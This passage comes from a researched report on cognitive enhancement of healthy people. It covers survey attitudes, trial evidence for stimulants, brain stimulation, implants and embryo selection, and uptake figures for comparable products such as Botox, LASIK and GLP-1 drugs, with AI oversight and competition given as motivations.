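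People were also much less inclined to ban a product than to refuse it. Only 6% of respondents chose prohibition, and only 13% did even among those who would refuse a product whatever the benefit. The question somewhat understates support for a ban, because prohibition was the last point on a scale from 0 to 10 and more people might have chosen it in a yes-or-no question.

Products meant to improve thinking caused the most ethical concern, yet respondents wanted less regulation of them than of cosmetic or health products. They were also more willing to subsidise thinking products than cosmetic ones. Immordino and colleagues infer that people worry more about who could afford these products than about safety. If so, a subsidy might win over some critics who would still object to a safer product.

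### Keeping up with AI as the reason

None of these experiments gave AI as the reason to enhance. Immordino and colleagues surveyed people nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, but their questionnaire did not mention AI. Grinschgl and colleagues began their 2023 paper with the fear that AI will replace people, but asked participants about enhancement in general. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, mention job losses to AI in their introduction. They asked people why they would accept or reject each method, but did not test whether giving AI as a reason changed their answers.

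No published experiment appears to have tested the central question of whether competition with AI would make people more willing to enhance themselves. The effect could go either way. People who fear for their jobs might want an implant, or they might want the government to restrict AI instead. Some might decide that even an enhanced person could not keep up.

A survey experiment could test this directly. Every participant would read the same description of a brain implant for healthy adults, covering the operation, the risk of bleeding and infection, and a modest improvement in memory and reasoning. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four groups, which would differ only in the next paragraph they read.

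| Group | What the next paragraph tells them |
|---|---|
| No reason | How the user charges the implant |
| Competition with people | Colleagues who have the implant get more done and win more promotions |
| Competition with AI | AI is taking over tasks in the participant's occupation, and employers are more likely to keep people who have the implant |
| Oversight of AI | A few thousand volunteers with implants could help to catch dangerous mistakes by AI systems |

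Without the group that reads about colleagues, nobody could tell whether AI had a special effect or whether any rival would have had the same one. The oversight paragraph tests the small-group route.

Participants would then say whether the law should allow the implant, whether they would have it themselves, and whether they would rather the government slowed AI down. Given the results on question order, the researchers should put these questions in random order and offer "not sure" as an answer. They could end by inviting people to join a real register of volunteers for future research, since signing up takes more commitment than answering a survey question.

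The sample has to be large because the effects are probably small. A reasonable target is a difference of five points, the size of the effect that Meyer and colleagues found for embryo selection. For two groups with true shares p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (2.39 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 2.39 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% across the three comparisons with the no-reason group, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise in willingness from 20% to 25% would take about 1,460 people per group. A rise from 50% to 55% would take about 2,080, because opinion near an even split is harder to measure. With 2,100 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would need 8,400.

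That is fewer people than Bard and colleagues surveyed, but it would be enough only if the sample already resembled the public. Meyer and colleagues had to weight some respondents more heavily than others to match the population, so their 6,823 people gave only about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 3,800. A similar loss would raise the total needed to about 15,000. Showing that competition with AI has a different effect from competition with colleagues could take even more people, because detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times the sample. Testing the next-generation route would need a second experiment of similar size, in which people of childbearing age answered questions about embryo screening.

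A questionnaire cannot reproduce the experience of losing a job to software, so the experiment would measure only people's first reaction to the argument. That would still help to judge the proposals. If willingness rose from 20% to 25%, three-quarters of adults would still not want an implant, which is far too many for the whole-public route. The small-group route already has more potential volunteers than it needs, so the most important result there would be whether the oversight paragraph made people more or less likely to say that the law should allow the implant.

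## Trials of whether enhancement works in healthy people

Most of the surveys and experiments described so far asked people about a product that works. The chip that Pew described would help healthy people think faster and more accurately, and Bard and colleagues promised respondents an improvement of 10% or 50%. Real products have a much weaker record. Drugs and brain stimulation have produced small gains on some tests in healthy adults. Trials of communication through brain implants have enrolled only patients, and no published study has measured the intelligence of children whose parents chose them as embryos for a high genetic score.

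### Stimulants on laboratory tests

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pools 47 studies in which healthy adults who had slept normally took a stimulant or a placebo and then did tests of memory, attention or self-control. Because the studies used different tests, the paper converts every result into an effect size, which is the average score on the drug minus the average score on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

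With an effect size of 0.2, the average person on the drug would score higher than about 58 of every 100 people on a placebo, compared with 50 if the drug had no effect.

| Drug | Studies | Average effect | Plausible range (95% confidence) | Skills that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), self-control (0.27) |
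| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating the contents of memory (0.28) |
| Dexamphetamine, a form of amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

Dexamphetamine has the same average effect as methylphenidate, but its results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be zero. Roberts and colleagues conclude that it produces no improvement and that researchers can probably stop studying it as an enhancer. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because they are also compatible with a moderate benefit. Modafinil probably has a real effect, but it fell within the range the researchers treated as too small to matter.

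The true effects may be smaller still, because another 22 papers did not report enough data to be pooled, and many of them found no benefit. The analysis covered only the first dose of a drug, usually tested an hour and a half to two and a half hours after people took it, so it cannot show the effects of taking a stimulant every day for a term or a year.

Later work is no more encouraging. Setionago (2025) reported a study in which a low dose of methylphenidate made healthy adults more accurate on some memory tasks but did not improve their thinking overall. Chmiela, Czesyk and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Prescription Stimulant Use and Health-Related Decision-Making*, reviewed the literature and found no reliable gain in attention, working memory or processing speed among healthy people. This contradicts the pooled figure of 0.42 for attention. That figure is better evidence,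 because Chmiela and colleagues discussed a selection of papers without combining their results, but it rests on only five studies.

### A mock exam

Students take stimulants to pass exams, but laboratory tests isolate one skill at a time. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 healthy students 35 minutes to study four short texts on subjects such as Viking settlements and submarine warfare, then gave them an exam on the texts the next day. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the rest took only placebos.

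The placebo group averaged 37.8 out of 72 points, the students who took the drug before studying averaged 39.4, and those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and Sambeth and colleagues concluded that the drug does not improve exam performance.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Students' scores had a standard deviation of about nine points, so an effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be just under two points. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take roughly 360 students in each group, and these groups had about 25. The results are consistent with the drug doing nothing or helping a little.

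Two extra points would be about 5% more marks than the placebo group earned, or roughly a third of a grade on the university's ten-point scale. That is half the smaller of the two improvements that Bard and colleagues promised.

### Trying harder and doing worse

Checking an AI system's work is more like solving a hard puzzle than remembering a text. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested stimulants on the knapsack problem, a puzzle in which the player has to fill a bag with the most valuable combination of items that stays under a weight limit. Many everyday tasks, such as planning a delivery round, have the same structure. The number of combinations grows so quickly as items are added that nobody can try them all, so success depends on searching systematically.

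Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they took a different treatment (methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo) without knowing which, and attempted eight puzzles twice.

The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. On dexamphetamine, they moved about seven more items in and out of the bag per puzzle. Modafinil's effects on both measures were weaker and could have been chance. But people found the best combination about half the time with or without a drug, and the bags they packed on the drugs were worth slightly less. Each move also added less value, and the drop was about as large as if the puzzle had become one and a half steps harder on a scale from zero to four.

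People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those below average on the placebo tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues traced this to the first full bag each person packed, which was more random on the drugs. Randomness hurts a systematic player more, while a weaker player can benefit just from spending more time.

This matters for the small-group route, because any team chosen to oversee AI would consist of strong performers. The evidence comes from only 40 people, one kind of puzzle and a single dose of each drug, but it fits a wider pattern. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which stimulants helped low performers most, while high performers did not improve but believed they had. A drug that makes overseers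 more confident but no more accurate could be worse than no drug.

### Stimulants as a substitute for sleep

Kay and colleagues also offer an explanation for these results. They analysed brain scans of 5,795 American children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together. In children who had taken a stimulant, this pattern differed in networks linked to wakefulness and reward, and resembled the pattern in children who slept longer. It did not differ significantly in the networks that control attention. The researchers then scanned five healthy adults with and without 40 milligrams of methylphenidate and found the same main changes.

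School grades followed a similar pattern. Children who had ADHD or slept too little did better if they took a stimulant. Children who slept enough and did not have ADHD had no better grades or test scores on the drugs, though they reacted about a tenth of a second faster on one task. Doctors and parents had decided which children took stimulants, so unmeasured differences between the children could explain part of these results. The adult scans do not have that weakness, but they measured brain activity, not performance.

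If Kay and colleagues are right, some of what healthy users experience as enhancement is relief from tiredness, which could still be useful. *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 400 milligrams of modafinil reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours without sleep. A tired overseer on a night shift might make fewer mistakes on the drug. But according to the review, repeated doses may not prevent decline during longer periods without sleep and could make people overconfident.

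### Side effects in healthy users

In the mock exam, blood pressure and heart rate were higher after methylphenidate than after the placebo. Sambeth and colleagues also note that earlier research has linked the drug to abuse, psychosis, depression and suicidal thoughts. Roberts and colleagues consider modafinil less toxic and less likely to be abused, though an overdose can cause agitation, insomnia and tremor. Trials that give a few dozen healthy young people one dose are too short and too small to show how often serious problems would occur in people who took a stimulant throughout a career.

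Stimulants may also affect behaviour other than cognitive performance, such as honesty. In *Beyond attention*, a 2026 experiment, 151 healthy adults took methylphenidate, atomoxetine (another ADHD drug) or a placebo, then rolled a die and reported the result, with the chance to earn more by lying. People on methylphenidate were less dishonest than people on the placebo. One experiment with about 50 people per group is weak evidence, but it shows why a trial of enhanced overseers would have to measure behaviour as well as test scores.

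### Electrical brain stimulation

*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in which healthy adults did mental training with either a weak current through the scalp or a sham current. The real current added a small gain of 0.19 overall. The gain was 0.42 on tasks people had practised and 0.13 on memory tasks they had not, though the 0.13 could easily be chance. This suggests that stimulation makes people somewhat better at the exercise they are doing, but there is little evidence yet that the gain carries over to other thinking.

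### How fast patients communicate through implants

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and cannot speak intelligibly without help. His implant turns his attempts to talk into words, according to *Brain-computer device helps man speak* from the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the research. Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over two years and produced nearly two million words, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. He averaged 56 words per minute, and the implant allowed him to work full time.

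People who can move only a little can also type with an implant. Mass General Brigham, the American hospital group whose researchers helped develop one such system, describes two paralysed participants who typed by trying to move their fingers as if using an ordinary keyboard. The typing speed was about 22 words per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

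| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing with an implant | About 22 |
| Typing on a keyboard, typical adult | About 40 |
| Speaking through an implant at home, 2026 | 56 |
| Speaking through an implant, 2023 | 62 and 78, in two patients |
| Ordinary conversation | About 150 |

Two teams published the 2023 figures on the same day. Brown University (2023) reported that a woman with ALS had reached 62 words per minute, more than three times the earlier record. Metzger, Chang and colleagues, at the University of California, San Francisco, reported 78 words per minute for a woman paralysed by a stroke. Harrell's speed is no higher, although the patients and systems differ. The main advance is that Harrell could use his implant at home without researchers present, and that it was 99% accurate in controlled tests.

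Communicating at 56 words per minute is life-changing for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person would have to undergo brain surgery to use a method a third to half as fast as ordinary speech. Better software alone would not solve this, because a system that decodes attempts to speak cannot run faster than those attempts.

Decoding imagined speech might avoid that limit, since people can think a sentence faster than they can say it. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, describes a March 2026 demonstration by Kenneth Shock, an ALS patient in a Neuralink trial, whose implant produced audible words without him trying to speak aloud. Neuralink had not published peer-reviewed accuracy data, so we cannot tell from the demonstration how fast or reliable the method is.

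If an English word carries about ten bits of information, Harrell's 56 words per minute amount to roughly nine bits per second. Musk's target of a megabit per second is about 100,000 times as fast. No published trial shows that an implant has improved a healthy person's speed, memory or reasoning.

### Choosing among embryos

Babies born after polygenic screening are too few and too young for anyone to have tested whether they are more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. The expected gain has to come from a calculation. Compared with choosing an embryo at random, it is

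gain in IQ points = E(n) × r × 15 ÷ √2

E(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n embryos is expected to exceed the group's average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The correlation between the polygenic score and IQ, r, is the square root of the share of variation in IQ that the score explains. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points.

Dividing by √2 is necessary because embryos from the same parents are siblings. About half of the genetic variation in a population is between families and half is within them, so siblings' scores have only about 71% of the standard deviation found among unrelated people.

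A score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of √0.10, or 0.316, with IQ. For a couple with five embryos, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is 1.16 × 0.316 × 15 ÷ 1.41, or about 3.9 points.

That figure is an average over many families. Siblings' IQs usually correlate at about 0.5, so siblings can differ considerably in ways the score does not predict. The chosen child would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about six times in ten.

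The calculation also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. Capalbo and colleagues explain why it may not. Suppose parents with certain DNA variants tend to have more books at home, and the books help their children. Researchers comparing children from different families would link the variants to higher test scores, and the polygenic score would include this link. But a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so the part of the score that reflects the home would not help to choose between them.

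| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score works equally well among siblings | Gain if it is half as strong among siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |

Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten adds little more than a point, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Many transfers also fail. If each had an even chance of leading to a birth, and parents with five embryos transferred them one at a time, starting with the highest score, until one succeeded, the average gain among those who had a child would fall from 3.9 points to about 2.2. If the score were also half as predictive among siblings, the gain would be about 1.1 points.

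Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, has promised more, telling prospective customers that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points on average, the Guardian reported in 2024. According to the formula, choosing among ten embryos adds six points only if the score explains about 13.5% of the variation in IQ and works equally well among siblings, and the best embryo leads to a birth. Benson-Tilsen puts current scores at just over 12%, so the promise is close to the best case and well above what a typical couple should expect.

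Independent estimates have been lower. In 2019, using the weaker scores then available, the geneticist Shai Carmi and others calculated that the best-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points above the average. Carmi also worked on the review by Capalbo and colleagues, which covers only disease, partly because earlier research predicted that selecting for other traits would be of limited use.

Testing polygenic scores on siblings would settle much of the disagreement. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) tested disease scores this way in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*. One of them, Kian Sadeghi, founded Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening. Parents who want a more intelligent child would need the same test of an IQ score, preferably run by people who do not sell the score.

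### How far each method falls short

| Method | Best current estimate for healthy people | What the proposals need |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on laboratory tests, for a few hours | No leading proposal relies on them |
| Electrical stimulation | About 0.2 standard deviations when added to training | Faster thinking, in Conduit's plans for 2035 |
| Implants | No measured gain | A megabit per second, in Musk's proposal |
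| Embryo selection | About one to four IQ points | 50 points in Benson-Tilsen's calculation, and about 105 for his goal |
| Gene editing | Never tested for intelligence in people | The same as embryo selection |

Stimulants are the only method here that healthy people can take today and that has shown any overall benefit without training. But they would not enable an ordinary researcher to solve problems that no one can solve now. At most they might help a capable person work through a tiring day, and the knapsack experiment suggests they could make hard problems harder to solve.

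Better polygenic scores would help embryo selection, but the gains would be limited. If a score explained half of the variation in IQ, five times as much as in the example, choosing the best of five embryos would still raise expected IQ by only about nine points. A gain of 50 points would require choosing from tens of billions of embryos. This is why Benson-Tilsen wants laboratories to build or edit a genome instead of picking one from a single IVF cycle.

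Small average gains have a larger proportional effect at the extremes. About 120 of the roughly 90,000 American children born after IVF each year would normally have an IQ above 145. If all 90,000 gained 3.9 points, that number would more than double, to about 275. But millions of living people already have an IQ that high, and the extra 155 or so children a year would not be adults until the mid-2040s.

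## How many healthy people use stimulants, cosmetic procedures and weight-loss drugs

Healthy people take stimulants to study and work despite weak trial results. Many more pay for wrinkle injections, cosmetic operations, laser eye surgery or weight-loss drugs. These products and procedures vary widely in price, danger and permanence, and their sales measure uptake directly. But nobody records every injection or borrowed pill, and most figures come from surveys or from surgeons' societies, which have an interest in a growing market.

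### Caffeine and prescription stimulants

Drinking coffee to stay sharp in a meeting counts as cognitive enhancement, and few people seem to object in principle to changing their brain chemistry with a familiar, cheap and legal product. About 85% of Americans have at least one caffeinated drink a day, according to a 2014 study that used week-long drink diaries. Many of them drink it for the taste or out of habit, so the share seeking a mental boost is smaller.

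Prescription stimulants have spread much less. The main American source is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a government survey of tens of thousands of people a year. Wilson Compton and colleagues analysed its 2015 and 2016 editions and found that 6.6% of adults had taken a prescription stimulant in the previous year. Most took it as prescribed, but 2.1% of adults had misused it, meaning they took someone else's pills or took their own in a way the doctor had not directed. Of those who misused stimulants, 56% did so mainly to be more alert or to concentrate, which is about 1.2% of adults, or three million people.

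Misuse does not seem to have grown since. In the 2023 survey, 1.4% of people aged 12 or over, about 3.9 million, had misused a stimulant in the previous year. The survey moved partly online in between, so the apparent fall may not be real.

These figures miss healthy or nearly healthy people who get their own prescription. American pharmacies dispensed over 50% more stimulant prescriptions in 2022 than in 2012. Many of the new patients surely had previously undiagnosed ADHD. Others were probably near the diagnostic cut-off and might have borrowed a friend's pills ten years earlier. No survey separates the two groups, so the number of people using stimulants for enhancement is higher than the misuse figure by an unknown amount.

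The largest international estimate comes from the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire. Larissa Maier and colleagues used its 2015 and 2017 editions to study people without ADHD in 15 countries. Participants reported whether they had used prescription drugs, such as modafinil, or illegal stimulants, such as cocaine, to improve their thinking in the previous year. The share who had done so rose from 5% to 14% overall, from 5% to 23% in Britain and from 3% to 16% in France. The United States had the highest share, at nearly 30%. About half of the users got the drugs from friends.

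The American figure is more than ten times the rate of misuse in the government survey. Including cocaine explains some of the difference, but the main reason is that people choose to take the Global Drug Survey, and people who use drugs are more likely to be interested in it. The survey therefore does not measure how common enhancement is in any country. The rise is more credible because both editions relied on volunteers, but different kinds of people may have volunteered in 2017.

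### Why estimates for students run from 5% to 35%

The wide range that Bard and colleagues cite goes back at least to a 2008 review by Timothy Wilens and colleagues, which found that between 5% and 35% of college-age people had used stimulants non-medically in the previous year. Some of them wanted to stay awake at a party or lose weight, so the figures include use that had nothing to do with thinking.

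Estimates of how many students use drugs to improve their mental performance depend heavily on which drugs are counted. In a Swiss survey by Maier and colleagues, 13.8% of students said they had used a drug for this purpose. That figure includes sedatives, beta-blockers (heart drugs that calm nerves before an exam) and alcohol, which 5.6% had used. Only 4.1% had used methylphenidate, so quoting 13.8% as the rate of stimulant use would overstate it more than threefold.

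Estimates also depend on the period a survey covers. Sean McCabe and colleagues surveyed 10,904 students at 119 American colleges in 2001 and found that 6.9% had ever used a prescription stimulant non-medically, 4.1% had done so in the past year and 2.1% in the past month. The rate for the past year ranged from zero at some colleges to 25% at others, so a survey of a single campus is a poor guide to students in general.

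Schelle and colleagues note that surveys have found enhancement drug use among academics and surgeons as well as students, but people may hide their use. A German study asked surgeons in two ways whether they had taken a drug to improve their thinking. In an ordinary anonymous questionnaire, 8.9% said they had. The study also used a randomised method, in which chance decides which of two questions each person answers and only that person knows which one it was. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether someone has used a drug, but the researchers can still estimate the overall rate because they know the odds. This method gave an estimate of 19.9%.

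Finally, the people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Among the studies of attitudes in Schelle and colleagues' review, reported response rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and many studies reported none because they recruited whoever was easy to reach. The Swiss survey had a response rate of 22%. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 students at a college take stimulants, and half of them reply to a survey, but only a fifth of the other students do. The researchers would receive 50 replies from users and 180 from non-users, a response rate of 23%, and would conclude that 22% of students take stimulants when only 10% do.

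A 2015 pooled analysis of American studies estimated that about 17% of college students misused stimulants. That is probably a fair middle estimate of how many had ever done so or had done so recently, but it is too high for regular use. The American survey series Monitoring the Future found that about one in ten college students had used the amphetamine Adderall without a prescription in 2013, and later surveys in the series found lower rates. Only a minority of students misuse stimulants, even though they face frequent exams and have friends with prescriptions.

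### Counting cosmetic procedures

Cosmetic procedures have been tracked for longer and in more detail. The International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery (ISAPS) counted over 35 million worldwide in 2025, according to its *New Global Aesthetics Report* (2026). For 2024, its *Aesthetic Procedures Close to 38 Million in 2024* (2025) reported 17.4 million operations and 20.5 million non-surgical treatments, and growth of 42.5% in four years. The 2025 total is two to three million lower than the 2024 total, and close to the 34.9 million for 2023 in ISAPS's *Aesthetic procedures close to 35 million in 2023* (2024).

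The ISAPS estimates are too imprecise to show that worldwide demand for cosmetic procedures has peaked. ISAPS surveys a small share of surgeons and scales up their answers. For its 2014 survey, it invited about 35,000 surgeons and based its worldwide estimates on 1,391 of them. A change in who replied could easily raise or lower the total by a few million procedures.

The American Society of Plastic Surgeons (ASPS) publishes more detailed figures for the United States. Its *Annual Plastic Surgery Statistics* reports 1,523,330 cosmetic operations in 2025, up 7% from 1,425,390 in 2024. But the previous year's tables gave the 2024 total as 1,585,878, and by that count operations fell 4%. The newer list leaves out some operations, such as ear surgery, but that explains little of the gap, since the 2024 figure for liposuction alone dropped from 349,728 to 320,155 between editions.

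The two societies also disagree about the size of the American market. *Surgical Times* reported that ISAPS counted 6.1 million procedures of all kinds in the United States in 2023, and 8.8 million botulinum toxin treatments worldwide. Yet ASPS counted 9.9 million botulinum toxin treatments in the United States alone in 2024. ISAPS includes only work by plastic surgeons, while the ASPS estimate presumably includes other providers, such as dermatologists.

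Neither society is likely to count everyone who has a cosmetic procedure. Luisa (2026), in *6 milhões de brasileiros já fizeram procedimentos estéticos com não médicos*, reports that six million Brazilians have had cosmetic procedures from people who are not doctors, with lower prices and recommendations from friends and relatives among the main reasons. If cognitive enhancement became popular, an unofficial market would probably grow alongside the official one, as it already has for stimulants, and official figures would understate uptake.

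### Botulinum toxin since 2002

Botulinum toxin, best known by the brand name Botox, blocks the nerve signals that make muscles contract. Injections between the eyebrows soften frown lines for three to four months. American doctors had used it for years to treat muscle spasms, and some were already injecting it for wrinkles when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved that use in April 2002.

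ASPS counted about 1.1 million wrinkle injection treatments in 2002 and 3.8 million in 2005. Growth then slowed to an average of about 5% a year, and the total reached 9,883,711 in 2024. The society changed its methods during this period, so the early surge is more certain than the exact growth rate afterwards. It gave no total for 2025 because it was looking for a better data source, but wrinkle injections still made up about half of all minimally invasive treatments.

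Those 9.9 million treatments went to far fewer people, because the effect wears off and customers repeat the treatment. If the average customer has two or three sessions a year, there are between three and five million customers, or 1% to 2% of American adults. Botulinum toxin is one of the most commercially successful cosmetic treatments, yet after more than two decades on the market, perhaps one adult in 70 uses it in a given year. The share who have ever tried it must be higher.

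### Injections against operations

Americans had over 28.5 million minimally invasive cosmetic treatments in 2024, about 18 for every cosmetic operation, according to a Fox News report citing the American Society of Plastic Surgeons. This is partly because an injection lasts for months and a facelift for years, so people repeat injections more often. But price, recovery time and fear must also matter. British respondents similarly preferred worn devices to implants.

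Cosmetic surgery still has a large market. Fewer than one American adult in 175 has an operation each year, since surgeons often combine liposuction with other operations on the same patient and that figure counts each one separately. In the 2016 Pew survey that also asked about brain chips, about 4% of American adults said they had had elective cosmetic surgery at some point.

Consulting a surgeon takes more effort than answering a poll, but it does not reliably lead to surgery. In the society's survey of its members, 88% of surgeons had received enquiries about tummy tucks from people using weight-loss drugs, more than for any other operation on the body, yet the number of tummy tucks rose by only 2% in 2025. Thigh lifts and arm lifts, which surgeons discussed slightly less often with these patients, rose by 20% and 21%. ASPS suggests that some people are still weighing up the cost and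 recovery.

When surgeons were asked for up to three of the main reasons people seek plastic surgery, 75% chose restoration after changes such as pregnancy, ageing or weight loss, and about two-thirds chose enhancement. Patients did not answer the question themselves, and surgeons may prefer to describe their work as restoration. But the fastest-growing age group was people aged 66 and over, who have more to restore, while the number of procedures among 18- to 25-year-olds fell by 9%, according to ASPS's *Lift Procedures Led Growth as Demand for Restoration Drove Plastic Surgery*.

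A memory product might likewise find its first customers among older people who want the memory they had at 40. Most Americans in the Pew survey favoured brain implants for age-related mental decline. These buyers would make implant surgery more familiar, but few would be starting careers in AI research or oversight.

### Laser eye surgery

Laser eye surgery is the closest thing to an operation that makes a healthy person function better. A surgeon reshapes the cornea, the clear front of the eye, so light focuses properly on the retina. In the most common version, LASIK, the surgeon cuts a thin flap in the cornea and folds it back before reshaping the tissue underneath. The operation takes minutes, the patient stays awake, and many people can drive without glasses the next day.

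Most people who have surgery for short sight already see well with glasses or contact lenses. The surgery could count as therapy, since short sight is a defect, but these patients accept a permanent change to a delicate organ to be free of a harmless aid. A healthy person who bought a brain implant to replace a keyboard would be making much the same choice.

The FDA approved the first laser for correcting short sight in 1995. By 2018, roughly 9.5 million Americans had had laser eye surgery, or about 4% of adults and perhaps one in ten of those with short sight. The annual number of operations peaked at about 1.4 million in 2000, came close to that level again in 2007, then fell by about half within a few years as the recession hit. Insurers rarely pay for the surgery, which usually costs $4,000 to $5,000 for both eyes. Successful patients also don't need to have it again.

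Side effects did not prevent this uptake. In studies by the FDA and other government bodies, up to 46% of patients who had no visual symptoms before the surgery had at least one three months later, such as halos around lights. Fewer than 1% of patients had great difficulty with everyday activities because of their symptoms, and more than 95% were satisfied with their vision. Patients seem willing to accept minor side effects when they notice the benefit every day.

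### Weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. The first reached the American market in 2005 as a treatment for diabetes. The FDA approved one for weight loss in 2014, but use grew rapidly only after it approved semaglutide (Wegovy) for weight loss in 2021. In the main trial, people on semaglutide lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks.

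Gallup asked American adults whether they had used an injectable drug to lose weight, and KFF, a health policy research group, asked about the use of GLP-1 drugs for any purpose.

| Poll | Early 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: have used injections for weight loss | 5.8% | 12.4% (summer) |
| KFF: have ever taken a GLP-1 drug | 12% | 18% (November) |
| KFF: taking one now | 6% | 12% (November) |

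Use for weight loss more than doubled in about 18 months. No other product in this comparison has spread as quickly.

Most people who take GLP-1 drugs are not healthy, however. In KFF's 2024 poll, 62% of people who had taken one did so mainly for a chronic condition such as diabetes or heart disease, and 38% mainly to lose weight. Doctors are supposed to prescribe the drugs for weight loss only to people who have obesity, or who are overweight and have a related illness. About 40% of American adults have obesity, so the drugs had a very large medical market from the start. Far fewer people have paralysis, the condition that Neuralink treats, so medical use will not make brain implants familiar nearly as quickly.

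A 2025 study of about 125,000 American adults who had started a GLP-1 drug found that 65% of those without diabetes stopped within a year, compared with 47% of those with diabetes. Cost, side effects and shortages all contributed. In a separate trial, people who stopped semaglutide had regained about two-thirds of the lost weight a year later. For a proposal that needs most people to stay enhanced, the relevant figure is the number of current users, not the number who have ever tried the product.

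### The products side by side

All figures in the table are for the United States, and the years run to December 2026.

| Product | Years since approval | Share of adults reached | Cost to the user | Can the user reverse it? | How visible is the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | Needed none; in use for centuries | About 85% of people, daily | Up to a few dollars a day | Yes, within hours | Felt within an hour |
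| Prescription stimulants, misused to think better | 71 (methylphenidate) | About 1% a year | A few dollars a pill | Yes, within a day, unless dependent | Felt as alertness; better thinking is hard to confirm |
| Botulinum toxin for wrinkles | 24 | 1% to 2% a year | Several hundred dollars a session | Wears off in three to four months | Visible within two weeks |
| Cosmetic surgery | No single approval | About 4% ever, in 2016 | Several thousand dollars or more | Rarely in full | Visible once healed |
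| Laser eye surgery | 31 | About 4% ever, by 2018 | $4,000 to $5,000 for both eyes | No | Obvious within days |
| GLP-1 drugs | 12 for weight loss; 5 for semaglutide | 12% ever, for weight loss; 18% for any purpose | About $1,350 a month at Wegovy's list price; $349 for cash buyers in late 2025 | Yes, but most of the weight returns | Visible within months, and on the scales sooner |

The shares do not all measure the same thing. The number of people who have ever had a one-off operation builds up over time, whereas the number using a drug can fall as quickly as it rises. The rates for stimulants and botulinum toxin cover a single year, so they look small beside the others.

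### What the fast products share

Botulinum toxin in its first years and GLP-1 drugs more recently spread fastest. Doctors had already used both for years to treat other conditions, so they knew how to give them and had some idea of the dangers. Both are injections that don't require an operating theatre, and customers can try one dose and then stop. Other people can see the results and may ask about them, so satisfied customers attract new ones.

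Being easy to stop is clearly not enough to make a product widely used, because stimulants wear off within a day and few people have used them. Unlike caffeine, they require a prescription and are illegal to share, and they are more dangerous. A product doesn't have to be reversible to be popular either, since millions of people have had irreversible laser eye surgery. Patients can judge the results of both popular operations without a test. The six products differ in too many ways to prove which feature matters most, but a visible benefit fits the pattern better than reversibility does.

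Today's enhancement methods do badly by that standard. A student cannot easily tell whether a pill raised her exam mark by two points, and parents can never see the child they would have had from another embryo. An implant that let its owner recall every name and appointment might meet the standard, but one that made thinking a few per cent faster probably would not, even if the average gain were valuable across a whole economy.

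If a safe implant spread as widely as laser eye surgery had by 2018, about 4% of American adults, or roughly ten million people, would have it after 23 years. The company selling it would be very profitable, and the implant would have reached a thousand times more people than the small-group route needs, but the whole-public route would have barely begun.

### Why cosmetic surgery may mislead about brain surgery

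Cosmetic surgery seems much safer than getting a brain implant. In a study of about 129,000 American cosmetic surgery patients, roughly 2% had a major complication within a month, such as one that sent them back to hospital. In the BrainGate trial of brain implants, there were six serious device-related events among 14 participants. The rates are not directly comparable, because those participants were paralysed and kept their implants for much longer than a month, and newer devices may do better. But a healthy person buying an implant would still have to accept a danger that few cosmetic surgery patients face.

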